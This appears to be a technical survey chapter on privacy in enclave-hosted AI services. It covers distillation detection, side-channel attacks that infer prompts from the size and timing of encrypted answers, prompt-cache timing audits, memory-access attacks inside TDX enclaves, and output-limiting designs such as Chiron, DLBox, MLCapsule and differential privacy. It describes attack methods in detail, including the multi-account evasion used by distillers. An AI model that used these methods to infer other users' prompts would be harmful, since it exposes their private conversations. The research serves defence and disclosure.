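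An enclave doesn't change this attack, but attestation could help an attacker confirm a guess at the system prompt. Gloria Z (2026) argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the hardware's measurement should cover everything that influences the model's behaviour, which would include a fixed system prompt. If the attestation contained a separate hash of that prompt, an attacker could hash each guess and check for a match. The guess would have to match the whole prompt exactly, so a short, standard instruction would be much easier to confirm than a long one. The developer can prevent this check by adding a secret random string to the prompt file before hashing it.

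### Detecting extraction when prompts are confidential

A single prompt in a distillation campaign can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide complete reasoning. The campaign becomes apparent when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. A provider that can't read prompts can't compare them to find this pattern.

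Counting each customer's requests is a poor substitute. The 16 million exchanges reported in February came from about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 each. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 per account. A business that uses a model in its own software could easily send as many. (Limits enforced by the enclave itself are discussed later.)

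Much of the other evidence doesn't depend on the text. Even with end-to-end encryption, the provider can usually see who pays, which internet addresses connect, when requests arrive and how large the encrypted messages are. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, individual subscriptions with the throughput of a large company, and unusual ratios of usage to subscriptions. An enclave-hosted service could use all of these signs.

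But attackers can disguise these signs too. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some confidential services also hide metadata deliberately. Gloria Z explains that relays can stop an operator from singling out one user and sending that person's requests to a compromised machine. The same relays hide the addresses a provider would use to link an attacker's accounts.

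The detector could instead run inside the enclave, where the prompts are readable. Gloria Z outlines an arrangement in which classifiers check every input for misuse and send suspicious material to a second private system, which decides what to do. Attestation lets users check that the approved program is running, and a tamper-evident log could record activity without storing conversations.

The detector could catch a request that openly asks a model to reveal its hidden reasoning. Distillation is harder to catch, because the detector has to compare prompts from many accounts and a large service runs on many machines. Each enclave would have to keep some record of past prompts and share it. It could send a short numerical summary of each prompt to a central enclave, which would count similar summaries and report only groups above a certain size. That would reveal much less than a full log,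 but it would still create a lasting record of what customers asked about, and many customers choose a confidential service to avoid such a record.

Ordinary services that promise not to keep customers' prompts already face a version of this problem. In its chapter on biological research, Anthropic says state-linked users have abused such arrangements and argues that detecting misuse requires retaining some data. A strict confidential service would make the same promise to everyone and enforce it in hardware.

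The privacy objection applies to the detector's reports as well as to what the service stores, because reporting an account tells the operator something about that person's prompts. A report that 5,000 accounts sent nearly identical coding exercises reveals little about any individual. But an operator, or a government that can pressure one, could use the same system to report people who ask about a banned political party. Gloria Z counts the loss of personal privacy among the worst ways AI regulation could fail, and favours attested monitoring partly because outsiders could inspect its rules.

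That inspection complicates detecting distillation. If the provider publishes the detector, attackers can run it on their own machines and reword their prompts until they pass. If the provider keeps it secret, users have to accept a program they can't inspect that reads everything they write. Independent auditors could examine the detector privately, but users would have to trust the auditors and would need assurance that the detector hadn't changed since the audit. Attestation can provide that assurance if it covers the detector's weights and settings as well as its code.

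According to the September report, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent Claude their own users' conversations, which contained names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people. In one case, an engineer who believed he was using Kimi revealed live credentials from several Chinese companies. Anthropic could describe these cases because it could read the prompts, though the users had never knowingly dealt with Anthropic.

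Enclaves would help with that abuse. If Moonshot had offered Kimi through an attested enclave, with code that outsiders could inspect, a customer's software could have checked that the program ran Kimi and did not forward prompts elsewhere.

Attestation also limits how a provider can respond to suspected distillers. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers sent to them, and Google Threat Intelligence Group says its defences can make a student model perform worse. In an enclave-hosted service, the code that alters answers would be part of the measured program, so anyone allowed to inspect the program would know that it sometimes gives worse answers on purpose. An honest customer flagged by mistake would get those answers too, probably without knowing it. Blocking the account is easier to reconcile with a promise of faithful computation, and it gives the customer a decision they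 can appeal.

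## Prompts inferred from the size and timing of encrypted answers

Someone who can't decrypt a model's answer can still learn about it from the size and timing of the encrypted messages. Most chat services stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it so that users can start reading immediately. The length of each message depends on the length of the text inside it, and the gaps between messages depend on the model's computation. Researchers have used these signals to infer what a user asked about, and sometimes to reconstruct much of a conversation.

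An enclave doesn't hide the size or timing of its encrypted messages. They leave through network equipment run by the operator, so the operator is very well placed to watch them, even though the enclave is meant to keep the operator out. The traffic experiments described here used ordinary services or the researchers' own servers, without enclaves. However, the attackers recorded encrypted traffic and collected training examples by querying the same service as customers, and an enclave would have prevented neither step.

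### What an observer can read from streamed messages

TLS encryption hides a text but barely hides its length, because the ciphertext is only a fixed number of bytes longer than the original. Suppose encryption and the formatting around each token add 100 bytes in total. A service that streams "Take two pills daily" one token at a time then sends messages of 104, 104, 106 and 106 bytes (a space counts as part of the word after it). An observer who subtracts 100 from each gets token lengths of 4, 4, 6 and 6. "Send her roses today" has the same token lengths, so the observer can narrow down the sentence but can't yet identify it.

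Sending an answer in fewer, larger messages reduces how much information their sizes can reveal. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, each 1 to 16 characters long. If the service sends each token separately, each message has 16 possible lengths, or 4 bits, so the sizes can reveal at most 800 bits in total. If it sends five tokens at a time, there are 40 messages with 76 possible lengths each, and the limit falls to about 250 bits. If it sends the whole answer at once, the limit is about 12 bits, but the user has to wait four seconds for the answer at 50 tokens a second.

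Earlier research found that even the total number of tokens in an answer can indicate which language a user asked for in a translation (summarised in *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or, 2025).

The operator of an enclave has several advantages over an eavesdropper in a café. Messages reach the operator's equipment before the internet adds delays, so the operator can measure their timing more accurately. A virtual private network (VPN) hides a user's traffic from the café's Wi-Fi, but the traffic has left the VPN by the time it reaches the data centre. The operator may also know which customer each connection belongs to.

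### Sentences from token lengths

In 2024 several large services, including ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, streamed their answers in a way that exposed the length of every token. Some repeated the whole answer so far in each message, but an observer could still recover each token's length by subtracting the length of one message from that of the next.

Many different sentences can fit the same sequence of token lengths, which makes an answer hard to reconstruct. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) counted at least 880 English nouns with four letters and 905 with five, so a sentence missing one noun of each length has about 800,000 grammatical completions. They used language models to pick out the plausible ones. One model reconstructed an answer's first sentence from its token lengths. A second reconstructed each later sentence from its token lengths and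 the reconstructed text of the sentence before. If the first sentence was about applying a cream for an itch, the next might well say how often to apply it. The researchers also trained both models on sample answers from the target service, because AI assistants have a recognisable style and often repeat stock phrases.

The attack accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's answers and identified the topic of 55%. It recovers answers rather than prompts, though an answer often repeats the question or makes it obvious.

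Cloudflare responded by adding a string of random length to each streamed token, a defence that Weiss and colleagues had proposed. Many services also put several tokens in each message, so an observer sees only their combined length. Both measures make it much harder to work out individual words, but they leave patterns across the whole answer that later attacks exploited.

### Timing and speculative decoding

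Some methods of speeding up a language model make its speed depend on the text it generates. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own, then the small model drafts again. Accepted tokens arrive together, so predictable text arrives in bursts. Unusual text arrives more slowly because the large model rejects more of the draft, and when it rejects the first token, only the replacement arrives.

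Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, used the timing of encrypted answers to tell which of two known prompts a user had sent. They sent each prompt about 100 times, recorded the gaps between the returned messages, and fitted a statistical model to each set of gaps. They then checked which of the two models better matched the gaps in the user's traffic. On their own server, this worked nearly every time with every acceleration method they tested.

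An attacker observing the encrypted traffic could identify the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding, with over 90% precision on open-source systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, the attacker could only distinguish between particular messages or infer the user's language. An attacker who could also control part of the user's message recovered phone and credit card numbers, but only from open-source systems.

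Carlini and Nasr assumed perfect encryption that reveals nothing about a message's content, which fits an enclave well. The accuracy of their attack might still differ there, because Chrapek and colleagues saw occasional irregular delays in enclaves that could obscure the timing pattern.

Message sizes can reveal the same bursts more reliably, because network congestion delays a message without changing its length. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tried to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. They recorded answers to each question up to 30 times and trained a classifier on the message sizes. When the model was set to vary its answers only a little, the classifier was right 77.6% to 100% of the time across four types of speculative decoding, compared with 2% for random guessing. When the model was set to vary its answers more,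 accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6%.

These figures assume that the attacker has the exact list of questions. When Wei and colleagues trained the classifier on questions about common diseases instead, it identified the user's disease or symptom 20% to 40% of the time. Padding every token to the same length didn't solve the problem, because an observer could still see how many tokens arrived together.

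### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft ran the most extensive test of commercial services. Their goal was simpler: to detect whether a user is talking about a particular topic, in this case the legality of money laundering. They tested 28 models from providers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI, and published the results in November 2025.

The researchers wrote 100 versions of the question with the help of a language model, ranging from "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" to questions about international law. They sent each version to each model 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, each sent once. They inserted extra spaces at random to stop the services from reusing stored work. They recorded the encrypted traffic and kept only the size of each message and the time since the previous one.

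Three kinds of classifier learned to separate the target topic from everything else. The first, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees. The second, an LSTM, is a neural network that reads a sequence step by step. The third was a version of BERT, an older language model, adapted to read sizes and times as if they were words. The classifiers trained on 80 versions of the question and were tested on the other 20, so they couldn't succeed just by recognising a familiar wording.

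A classifier's recall is the share of target conversations that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the target. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. The researchers summarised this trade-off with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% on their test data.

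Seventeen of the 28 models scored above 97% with the best classifier for each. (According to the paper's text, 17 exceeded 98%, but its table shows only 13 at 98% or higher.) The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Message sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, the score reached 100% with sizes alone but never exceeded 64.3% with timing alone.

The researchers collected 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, and the attack's score kept rising as they trained it on more of them. Changing how random the model's answers were had no statistically significant effect.

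### Why false alarms matter so much

The target topic was far more common in the test data than it would be in real traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about the target.

In a hypothetical example, an observer monitors a million unrelated conversations and 100 about money laundering, and the classifier catches half of the 100. The table shows how many of its alarms would be correct at different false-positive rates (the share of unrelated conversations it wrongly flags).

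| False-positive rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50 | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 50 | 98% |

A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated conversations would raise 10,000 false alarms in a million of them, alongside its 50 correct ones. An investigator would have to look into about 200 people to find one who had asked about the topic.

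For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or projected that their classifier would catch 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision. For eight of those, projected precision stayed at 100% when the classifier caught half. These are the study's most alarming results but also its least certain, because the test sets may have been small. For four other models, projected precision was 10.5% when the classifier caught half, which is what one false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated test questions would produce. About 2,340 is a fifth of all the unrelated questions, a normal share to use for testing. If the tests were that small, "100%" means that the classifier raised no false alarms on about 2,340 unrelated questions.

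A run of 2,340 without a false alarm doesn't show that the false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000. If the true rate were 0.13%, such a run would still happen about 5% of the time, and precision at 50% recall would be just under 4%. Real traffic would also contain questions about tax evasion, bank regulation and fraud, which are harder to distinguish from questions about money laundering than typical Quora questions are.

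The researchers warn that the figures are projections, but they cite the consistent results across models as evidence of a real risk. Microsoft repeats the warning in its own account of the research, though it also says that a government could reliably identify users who ask about sensitive topics. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that traffic reveals a lot about topics. Nobody has measured how many innocent people a surveillance system would flag at this scale.

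An observer could reduce false alarms by following the same person over time. If false alarms occurred independently in one of every 1,000 conversations, only one person in a million would trigger them in both of two conversations. In practice they wouldn't be fully independent, since a tax lawyer might trigger them every day. A government may not need much precision if it only wants a list of people to watch more closely.

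### Padding, batching and injected messages

A service can disguise its traffic by adding text of random length to each message (random padding), by sending several tokens together (batching), or by mixing in fake messages (packet injection). McDonald and Bar Or tested all three on GPT-4o mini. They measured padding on live traffic and simulated the other two by altering recorded traffic.

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
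|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding (Azure) | 97.5% | 92.9% | Longer messages |
| Batches of five tokens (OpenAI) | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Injected packets (OpenAI) | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Even these small reductions could make a large difference at a ratio of 10,000 to 1. In the main experiment, every model that scored above 97% had a projected precision of 100% at 20% recall. For the four that scored between 90% and 93.4%, it was 1.5% or less. This helps explain why the researchers think padding has probably removed the practical risk from current attacks, even though the classifier still does well in the laboratory.

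Sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the other models in the batching test, but GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect, and the researchers don't know why. Injecting packets lowered the score based on message sizes from 90.0% to 72.1% for Grok 3 mini but had no useful effect for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Services that already batch their tokens varied in how exposed they were to the attack. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens per message, and the attack's projected precision against it was below 1%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Plus sent about 4.4 tokens per message and was still among the 17 most exposed models.

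Wei and colleagues measured how much padding it takes to hide speculative decoding. Random padding reduced the accuracy of their attack by 70% and made the contents of each message up to 8.7 times as long. Padding every message to one fixed size reduced accuracy by 98% but made the contents 230 times as long. The messages are tiny, so the total would still be small for one user. If they averaged four characters, 500 of them would grow from 2 kilobytes to 460, which is less than many photographs. The extra traffic would matter more to a service with millions of users.

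In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about existing defences. They examined seven common ways of building a language-model application and found full defences in only one. Most developers who build on another company's model can't easily change how it streams its answers. Heavy batching also makes an application feel slow, so services tend to use it sparingly.

One attack tries to reconstruct the whole conversation. The attacker first uses the target application as a customer and stores thousands of conversations along with their traffic. The attack then predicts the topic of a victim's conversation from its traffic and retrieves the stored conversations with the most similar traffic. A language model generates an answer that resembles those examples and fits the victim's message sizes. A second model guesses the prompt, and the attack uses the guessed answer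 and prompt to refine each other over several rounds.

On medical and legal applications, the attack recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation on average. The researchers count a reconstruction as successful if it has at least 50% semantic similarity to the original, so a successful reconstruction may convey the general meaning but still have important details wrong. The test applications also suited the attack, because medical questionnaires resemble one another and a similar stored conversation already contains part of the answer. However, the researchers report that the attack also worked on less familiar material.

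After McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or didn't reply. OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random text to each streamed message. Microsoft says it has confirmed that its fix reduces the attack to a level it no longer considers a practical risk. The scores for the 28 models all predate these fixes.

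The program inside the enclave has to pad each message before encrypting it. Many services put a separate gateway between the model and the internet. Padding added there, outside the enclave, would hide the original message sizes from people further along the network, but not from the operator. Users can confirm through attestation that the program running in the enclave includes the padding.

### Prompt caching

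A quick first token can reveal that someone has recently sent a similar prompt. Before a language model answers, it computes intermediate values for every token of the prompt. The values for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts with the same opening have the same values for that opening. A service can save these values after the first prompt and reuse them for the second, which is called prompt caching. If two customers ask different questions about the same 3,000-token contract and put the contract first, the model has to process the contract only once.

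Caching saves money and time, but it leaks information about prompts if customers share a cache. Suppose a company is secretly preparing to buy a competitor, and an employee pastes the draft announcement into an AI service. A journalist who has obtained the first page sends it to the same service and gets an unusually fast reply, which suggests that someone else has submitted the document recently. The journalist never sees the employee's prompt and has to know its opening already, so the test works much like membership inference on a training record.

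The size of the leak depends on who shares the cache. With a cache for each user, one person's prompts can't speed up the answers to another's. A cache for a whole organisation might let an employee check what the chief executive has been asking about. A global cache lets any customer test guesses about any other customer's prompts.

### A statistical audit of 17 providers

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) worked out how to detect this sharing without a provider's cooperation. They tested 17 providers in September and October 2024, but none of the tests involved enclaves.

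The null hypothesis was that the "victim" account's prompts do not affect how quickly the "attacker" account gets its first token. The test compared two sets of the attacker's response times. For the first, the attacker sent a new random prompt, which no cache could contain. For the second, the victim sent a random prompt up to 25 times, and the attacker then sent one with the same first 95% and a different ending. Without caching, the two sets should follow the same distribution. Each prompt consisted of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, so another customer had almost certainly not sent the same opening before.

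The researchers collected 250 response times for possible cache hits and 250 for known misses, then compared them with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of the possible hits arrive within 300 milliseconds and only 20% of the known misses do, the gap at that point is 0.4. With samples of this size, the probability that a gap of at least D arises by chance is about exp(−250D²). For D = 0.4, this is around 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

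Gu and colleagues required a probability below 10⁻⁸, or an even lower one when they ran several tests on the same service, so that they would almost never wrongly accuse a provider. A gap of about 0.27 is enough to reach 10⁻⁸. The largest tests used about 34 million tokens each and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat services.

The researchers first used one account as both victim and attacker, then two accounts in the same organisation where possible, and finally two unconnected accounts. They found caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven of these shared a cache among all customers of at least one model: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, the global sharing affected an embedding model, while GPT-4o mini shared its cache only within an organisation, as did Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Both companies' documentation described this arrangement,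 so the researchers could check their method against it.

A negative result doesn't prove that a provider has no cache. DeepSeek openly used one and reported cache hits in its replies, but the researchers found no difference in its response times. Missing it did no harm because DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate, but the test could also miss another provider's cache that is shared between users.

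OpenAI had not disclosed whether its text-embedding-3-small model processes text in one direction, as chat models do, but Gu and colleagues concluded from the audit that it does. The service reused the start of earlier prompts, which works only if each token's values don't depend on the tokens after it. Some embedding models compute each token's values from the whole text, so they can't reuse a prefix this way. Neither an enclave nor separate caches for each customer would hide the model's design, since a customer can run the test with a single account.

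The researchers notified the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending global sharing or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the sharing in its embedding model.

It is less clear how much a real attacker could have learned. The researchers could often recognise a cache hit from its response time. Their accuracy was fairly stable for prompts above about 1,000 tokens but fell towards chance as prompts got shorter. They also tried to recover an unknown prompt one token at a time, but failed because they couldn't reliably detect one extra matching token and every guess entered the cache and spoiled the next measurement. They suggest that a standard form with a few private details to fill in might be an easier target.

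Other researchers have got further by using the order in which a service answers requests. Their attack, PromptPeek, reconstructs other users' prompts from that order, according to Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*. Some services move requests that match the cache to the front of the queue, so an attacker who sends several guesses together can see which one the service answers first, without measuring small differences in time. The attack depends on that queueing rule and a shared cache.

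### Keeping caches apart in an enclave

Memory encryption doesn't separate the data of customers who share an enclave, because the same program serves them all and can read the whole cache. The service has to separate their data in some other way.

One option is to give each user a separate enclave, so that no other customer can test guesses against that user's cache. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) consider such a service, where only the legitimate user can send prompts to the model. But every enclave needs its own copy of the weights. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so this option suits small models better than large ones.

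Customers can share an enclave more cheaply if the program marks each stored prefix with one user's secret and reuses the prefix only for requests that carry the same secret. This gives the per-user caching that Gu and colleagues recommend, which they expect to keep much of the saving because different users seldom send prompts with long identical openings. A confidential service that hides its users' identities can't divide the cache by account, but each user's software could generate a random secret and include it in the encrypted request.

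Users can inspect the attested code to see whether it separates the cache, or run Gu and colleagues' audit from two accounts. The audit checks what the service does in practice, which helps when the code is too long or complicated for most users to judge.

Even if each user has a separate cache, an operator who sees a long encrypted request followed by an unusually quick first token can guess that the user has sent the same opening before, perhaps because they are still working on the same document. The service can hide this by delaying responses to cache hits so that they take as long as misses. Users then lose the extra speed, but the provider still saves computation.

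### Attacks that watch memory instead of messages

Other attacks recover prompts by watching how a program uses the computer's memory. They exploit flaws in the enclave's isolation, so better hardware or more careful code can stop them without changing any message the service sends. The size and timing of messages leak information even when isolation is perfect, because the messages still cross the operator's network.

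Jo and colleagues attacked a language model inside a real enclave, a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. They targeted PowerInfer, a program that saves time by reading only the weights it needs for each token. In many models, most neurons (the units in a layer) output zero for any given token, so PowerInfer skips the weights that would multiply those zeros. Which weights it reads therefore depends on the text.

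The operator still manages the enclave's memory, in units called pages. By temporarily blocking a page, the operator can tell when the enclave tries to use it. In one experiment, this revealed which of 100 neurons were active for each token. With a copy of the model's weights, the operator could then try likely tokens until one produced the same pattern. The reconstructed prompts and answers scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap on which an exact copy scores 1. The monitoring slowed the model by only 3.7% to 7.2%. A program that always read all the weights would not leak this way, but it would be slower.

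The step that turns a model's output into readable text can leak too. A model represents each token as a number, and the program looks up the corresponding text in a table. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) reconstructed answers by watching which parts of the processor's cache these lookups disturbed. The attacker was an ordinary program running on the same processor core as the model's software. The models ran on personal computers without enclaves, so the result doesn't show that the attack would work against an enclave.

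Power use may also leak information. Fu and colleagues inferred a user's age from the power consumption of a shared graphics card, again without an enclave. They report that NVIDIA responded to earlier research of this kind by recommending that confidential-computing customers turn off such measurements.

*OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against TDXRay, a memory attack that watches the table lookups used in tokenization, the step that converts a prompt into tokens, inside a TDX enclave. The attack recovered prompts with over 90% similarity to the originals. An existing technique called oblivious RAM hides such lookups by moving the data around so that the addresses reveal nothing, but it made tokenization between 53 and 369 times slower. Lee and colleagues instead keep several shuffled copies of the tables and reshuffle one while the others are in use. With three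 of the four models they tested, users waited no longer for the first token than they would have without the protection. An observer can still see how many bytes the prompt contains, so the researchers separately propose grouping requests into ranges of similar length.

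## Systems that limit what leaves the enclave

An enclave can enforce a rule about its own output, such as who may receive a trained model or how much noise a published statistic must contain. Attestation lets outsiders check that the rule is part of the program, but the protection still depends on how strong the rule is, and designers have tried rules that vary widely in strength.

### Confining hidden training code

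*Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system for companies that sell machine learning as a service. The customer has private data, the provider has private training code, and neither wants to show theirs to the other. Ordinary attestation doesn't help much, because the customer would have to read the code to know that it doesn't send the data away. Chiron runs the provider's code in a sandbox, a program that controls everything the code can read or send, and puts both inside an SGX enclave. The customer inspects and attests only the sandbox and a standard machine-learning library.

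In Chiron, the provider's code may use the network while it loads. Once the code requests the customer's data, the sandbox cuts off the network and the disk. The code can then choose a type of model and direct the training, but only by calling the library. Several enclaves can share the work by exchanging updates to the weights. They send messages of a fixed size at a fixed rate, so the code can't signal to its owner by sending more or fewer. In a test on photographs in 200 categories, Chiron's model classified 52.4% of new images correctly, compared with 55.1% for a model trained the ordinary way.

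The finished model is also an output. Hunt and colleagues conceded that a malicious training algorithm can build a model that reveals its training data in response to certain queries, and that they knew of no general remedy. Chiron therefore encrypts the model with the customer's key and lets only that customer query it, through another enclave. This works because the customer already has the data, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to sell access to the model.

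Some smaller leaks remain. The provider's code could encode a fact about the data in the number of training rounds or the total running time, both of which the provider can observe. Hunt and colleagues say such channels could leak dozens of bits, enough to reveal an identity number. Padding the running time to fixed steps would reduce this leak.

### Data carried out inside a trained model

Chiron's rule fails when the data's owner distrusts the person receiving the model. In *DLBOX*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Hur, Kim and colleagues consider a hospital that rents medical images to a start-up, which trains a model on them with its own code and takes the model away. Data owners often insist that such training happen on a computer with no network connection, and let out only the finished model. But a 43-megabyte model file can hold thousands of small images, and the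 start-up's code controls what goes into it.

An enclave alone wouldn't prevent this. Attestation would correctly show that the start-up's code had run unaltered, even though that code hid images in the model.

Hur and colleagues measured how many training images could leave in a single model under increasingly strict checks. They counted an image as leaked if a separate classifier labeled the reconstruction correctly and the reconstruction's pixels were close enough to the original's.

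| What the data owner requires | CIFAR-10 (60,000 images) | Faces (20,000) | Chest X-rays (15,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| The file is a model | 17,060 | 5,685 | 1,853 |
| The model is also accurate | 2,470 | 113 | 53 |
| The code also does nothing unrelated to training | About 3 | About 2 | 1 |
| Training treats every image equally (DLBox) | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

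A hospital that tested only the model's accuracy could approve a model that worked well and contained 53 patients' X-rays.

DLBox requires the start-up's code to prepare every record and compute its loss in the same way, and to use all the records to update the model. The code holds only references to the records and calls a trusted library, running in a separate enclave, to carry out each operation. DLBox logs what happens to every record and releases the model only if training followed these rules. DLBox lengthened the training of image models by 4% on average.

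The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they look. Hur and colleagues entered zero for every attack that they argue the rules exclude. The remaining attacks were attempts to reconstruct images from an honestly trained model, and 100 of these failed, but the attacker had no related images to work from. The count also leaves out membership inference, which Mo and colleagues call the mildest kind of privacy attack. For language models, Hur and colleagues measured only the slowdown.

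Hur and colleagues acknowledge that someone who already knows part of a record could write code that treats every record the same way but lets only that one affect the weights. Honest training also leaks data, as the memorised *Harry Potter* book shows. DLBox's rules block the crudest thefts with little overhead, which may be enough to make a hospital willing to share images, but they don't limit what an honestly trained model reveals.

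### Query limits on the customer's own computer

*MLCapsule*, by Hanzlik, Zhang and colleagues, limits how the model is used instead of how it is trained. It runs a provider's classifier in an SGX enclave on the customer's computer, so the customer's images never leave the machine and the customer can't read the weights. The provider checks the enclave's attestation, then sends it the weights and a maximum number of queries. The enclave counts queries and returns an error once the customer exceeds the maximum.

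The provider sends the weights to each user only once, so a customer can't reset the counter by creating a fresh enclave. Restoring an old copy of the counter is a more serious threat. The enclave keeps its encrypted state on the customer's disk, and SGX by itself can't verify that this state is the latest version. A real deployment would need a hardware counter or other machines to store the current value.

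The enclave can also examine the queries. Hanzlik and colleagues trained a detector to recognise the artificial images used in one attack on a model's design. It caught all 500 attack images in the test and wrongly flagged none of 500 ordinary ones, though the attack images were not disguised. They also added an existing detector of model stealing, which compares each query with earlier ones. They measured only its speed, and found that classifying small images took 4 to 13.5 times as long with it.

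Their defence against membership inference changes the confidences. If P is the model's list of confidences and T is the share of each category in the training data, the enclave returns

P′ = (1 − cα)P + cαT,

where α runs from 0 to 1 and is larger when the model is surer, and c sets the strength of the change. Suppose there are four equally common categories and c is 0.5. A top confidence of 0.97 becomes 0.65 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.63 (if the other three categories share the rest equally). The gap that gave away the training record has almost gone.

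In a test on CIFAR-100, the attack at first had a 97% chance of ranking a random training record above a random new one. With c near 0.5, this fell to almost 50%, about the same as guessing. But the defence leaves the predicted label unchanged, so the attack that needs only labels still works. The formula also contains no randomness, and the researchers didn't test an attacker who knew it and tried to reverse it.

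A customer can evade the controls inside the enclave by opening many accounts, because each account gets its own enclave with a separate counter and query history. If the limit is 1,000, a hundred accounts can send 100,000 queries, and each detector receives only a hundredth of the attack. The enclaves can't share their query histories, because the system promises customers that their data stay on their own machines. The provider therefore has to rely on checks before it sends the weights, such as payment details or proof of identity. It could also allow one account per processor, if the attestation identifies the chip, so that an attacker would have to obtain more computers. The distillation campaigns against Claude suggest that account checks alone are a weak barrier.

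### A limit on what one record can change

Differential privacy limits the effect of a record on the output, whatever method an attacker uses to study that output. Let D and D′ be neighbouring data sets, meaning that they differ by one record. A randomised computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

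The condition must also hold with D and D′ exchanged. When ε is small, the computation gives nearly the same distribution of outputs with the record as without it. The δ term lets the probabilities differ by slightly more than ε allows. δ needs to be tiny, because a program that published each record outright with probability δ would satisfy the definition.

The table shows how ε limits membership inference when δ is zero and the record is equally likely to be in or out of the data. The last column is the best accuracy any attacker could achieve, even one who knew every other record.

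| ε | e^ε | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| ln 3 (about 1.1) | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% |
| 10 | About 22,000 | 99.995% |

Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. The count is 120 if Ana's record is included and 119 if it isn't. The clinic adds random noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density at a distance t from zero is (ε/2)e^(−εt), with ε = 1. If the published figure is 121, the noise was 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. The densities are 0.184 and 0.068, so the figure is 2.72 times as likely if Ana is included. A figure of 118 is 2.72 times as likely if she isn't. No figure can be more than e^ε = 2.72 times as likely in one case as in the other.

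The noise is smaller than 3 about 95% of the time, so the clinic can still publish a useful count of 120, but a count of 2 would mean very little. The noise must also grow in proportion to the largest change one record could make. If one record could add five to the count, the clinic would need noise five times as large.

Publishing the count again with fresh noise reveals more. Each figure can favour one case by a factor of e, so two figures can favour it by e × e = e², and the total ε is 2. In general the values of ε add up, as do those of δ, though more careful accounting gives a lower total for many releases with a small ε. After 100 releases, the total ε is 100, and anyone who averages the figures will typically miss the true count by about 0.14, which is accurate enough to tell 120 from 119. The same addition applies to different questions about the same records, so a system has to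 keep a running total and stop when it reaches a set limit, called the privacy budget.

Further analysis of a figure that the clinic has already published doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, as long as nobody goes back to the records. The same is true of querying a model trained with differential privacy. Unlike the protection from MLCapsule's counter, the guarantee for the training data holds no matter how many queries a caller makes or how many accounts they use.

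### Noise added by attested code

Adding noise to an exact count requires access to that count. If a company's server adds the noise, users must trust the company not to look at their data or run the analysis again. If each phone adds noise before uploading, nobody sees the exact data, but the combined noise can obscure the result.

An enclave offers a third arrangement, which Google uses in its Android keyboard, Gboard, to find new words that many people type. In *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) report an ε of ln 3 per device per week. The earlier method added noise on the phone and gave a weaker guarantee against a server that looked at individual uploads, an ε of 10 per device per day. The new system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, while the old one took weeks and often found nothing in languages with few users.

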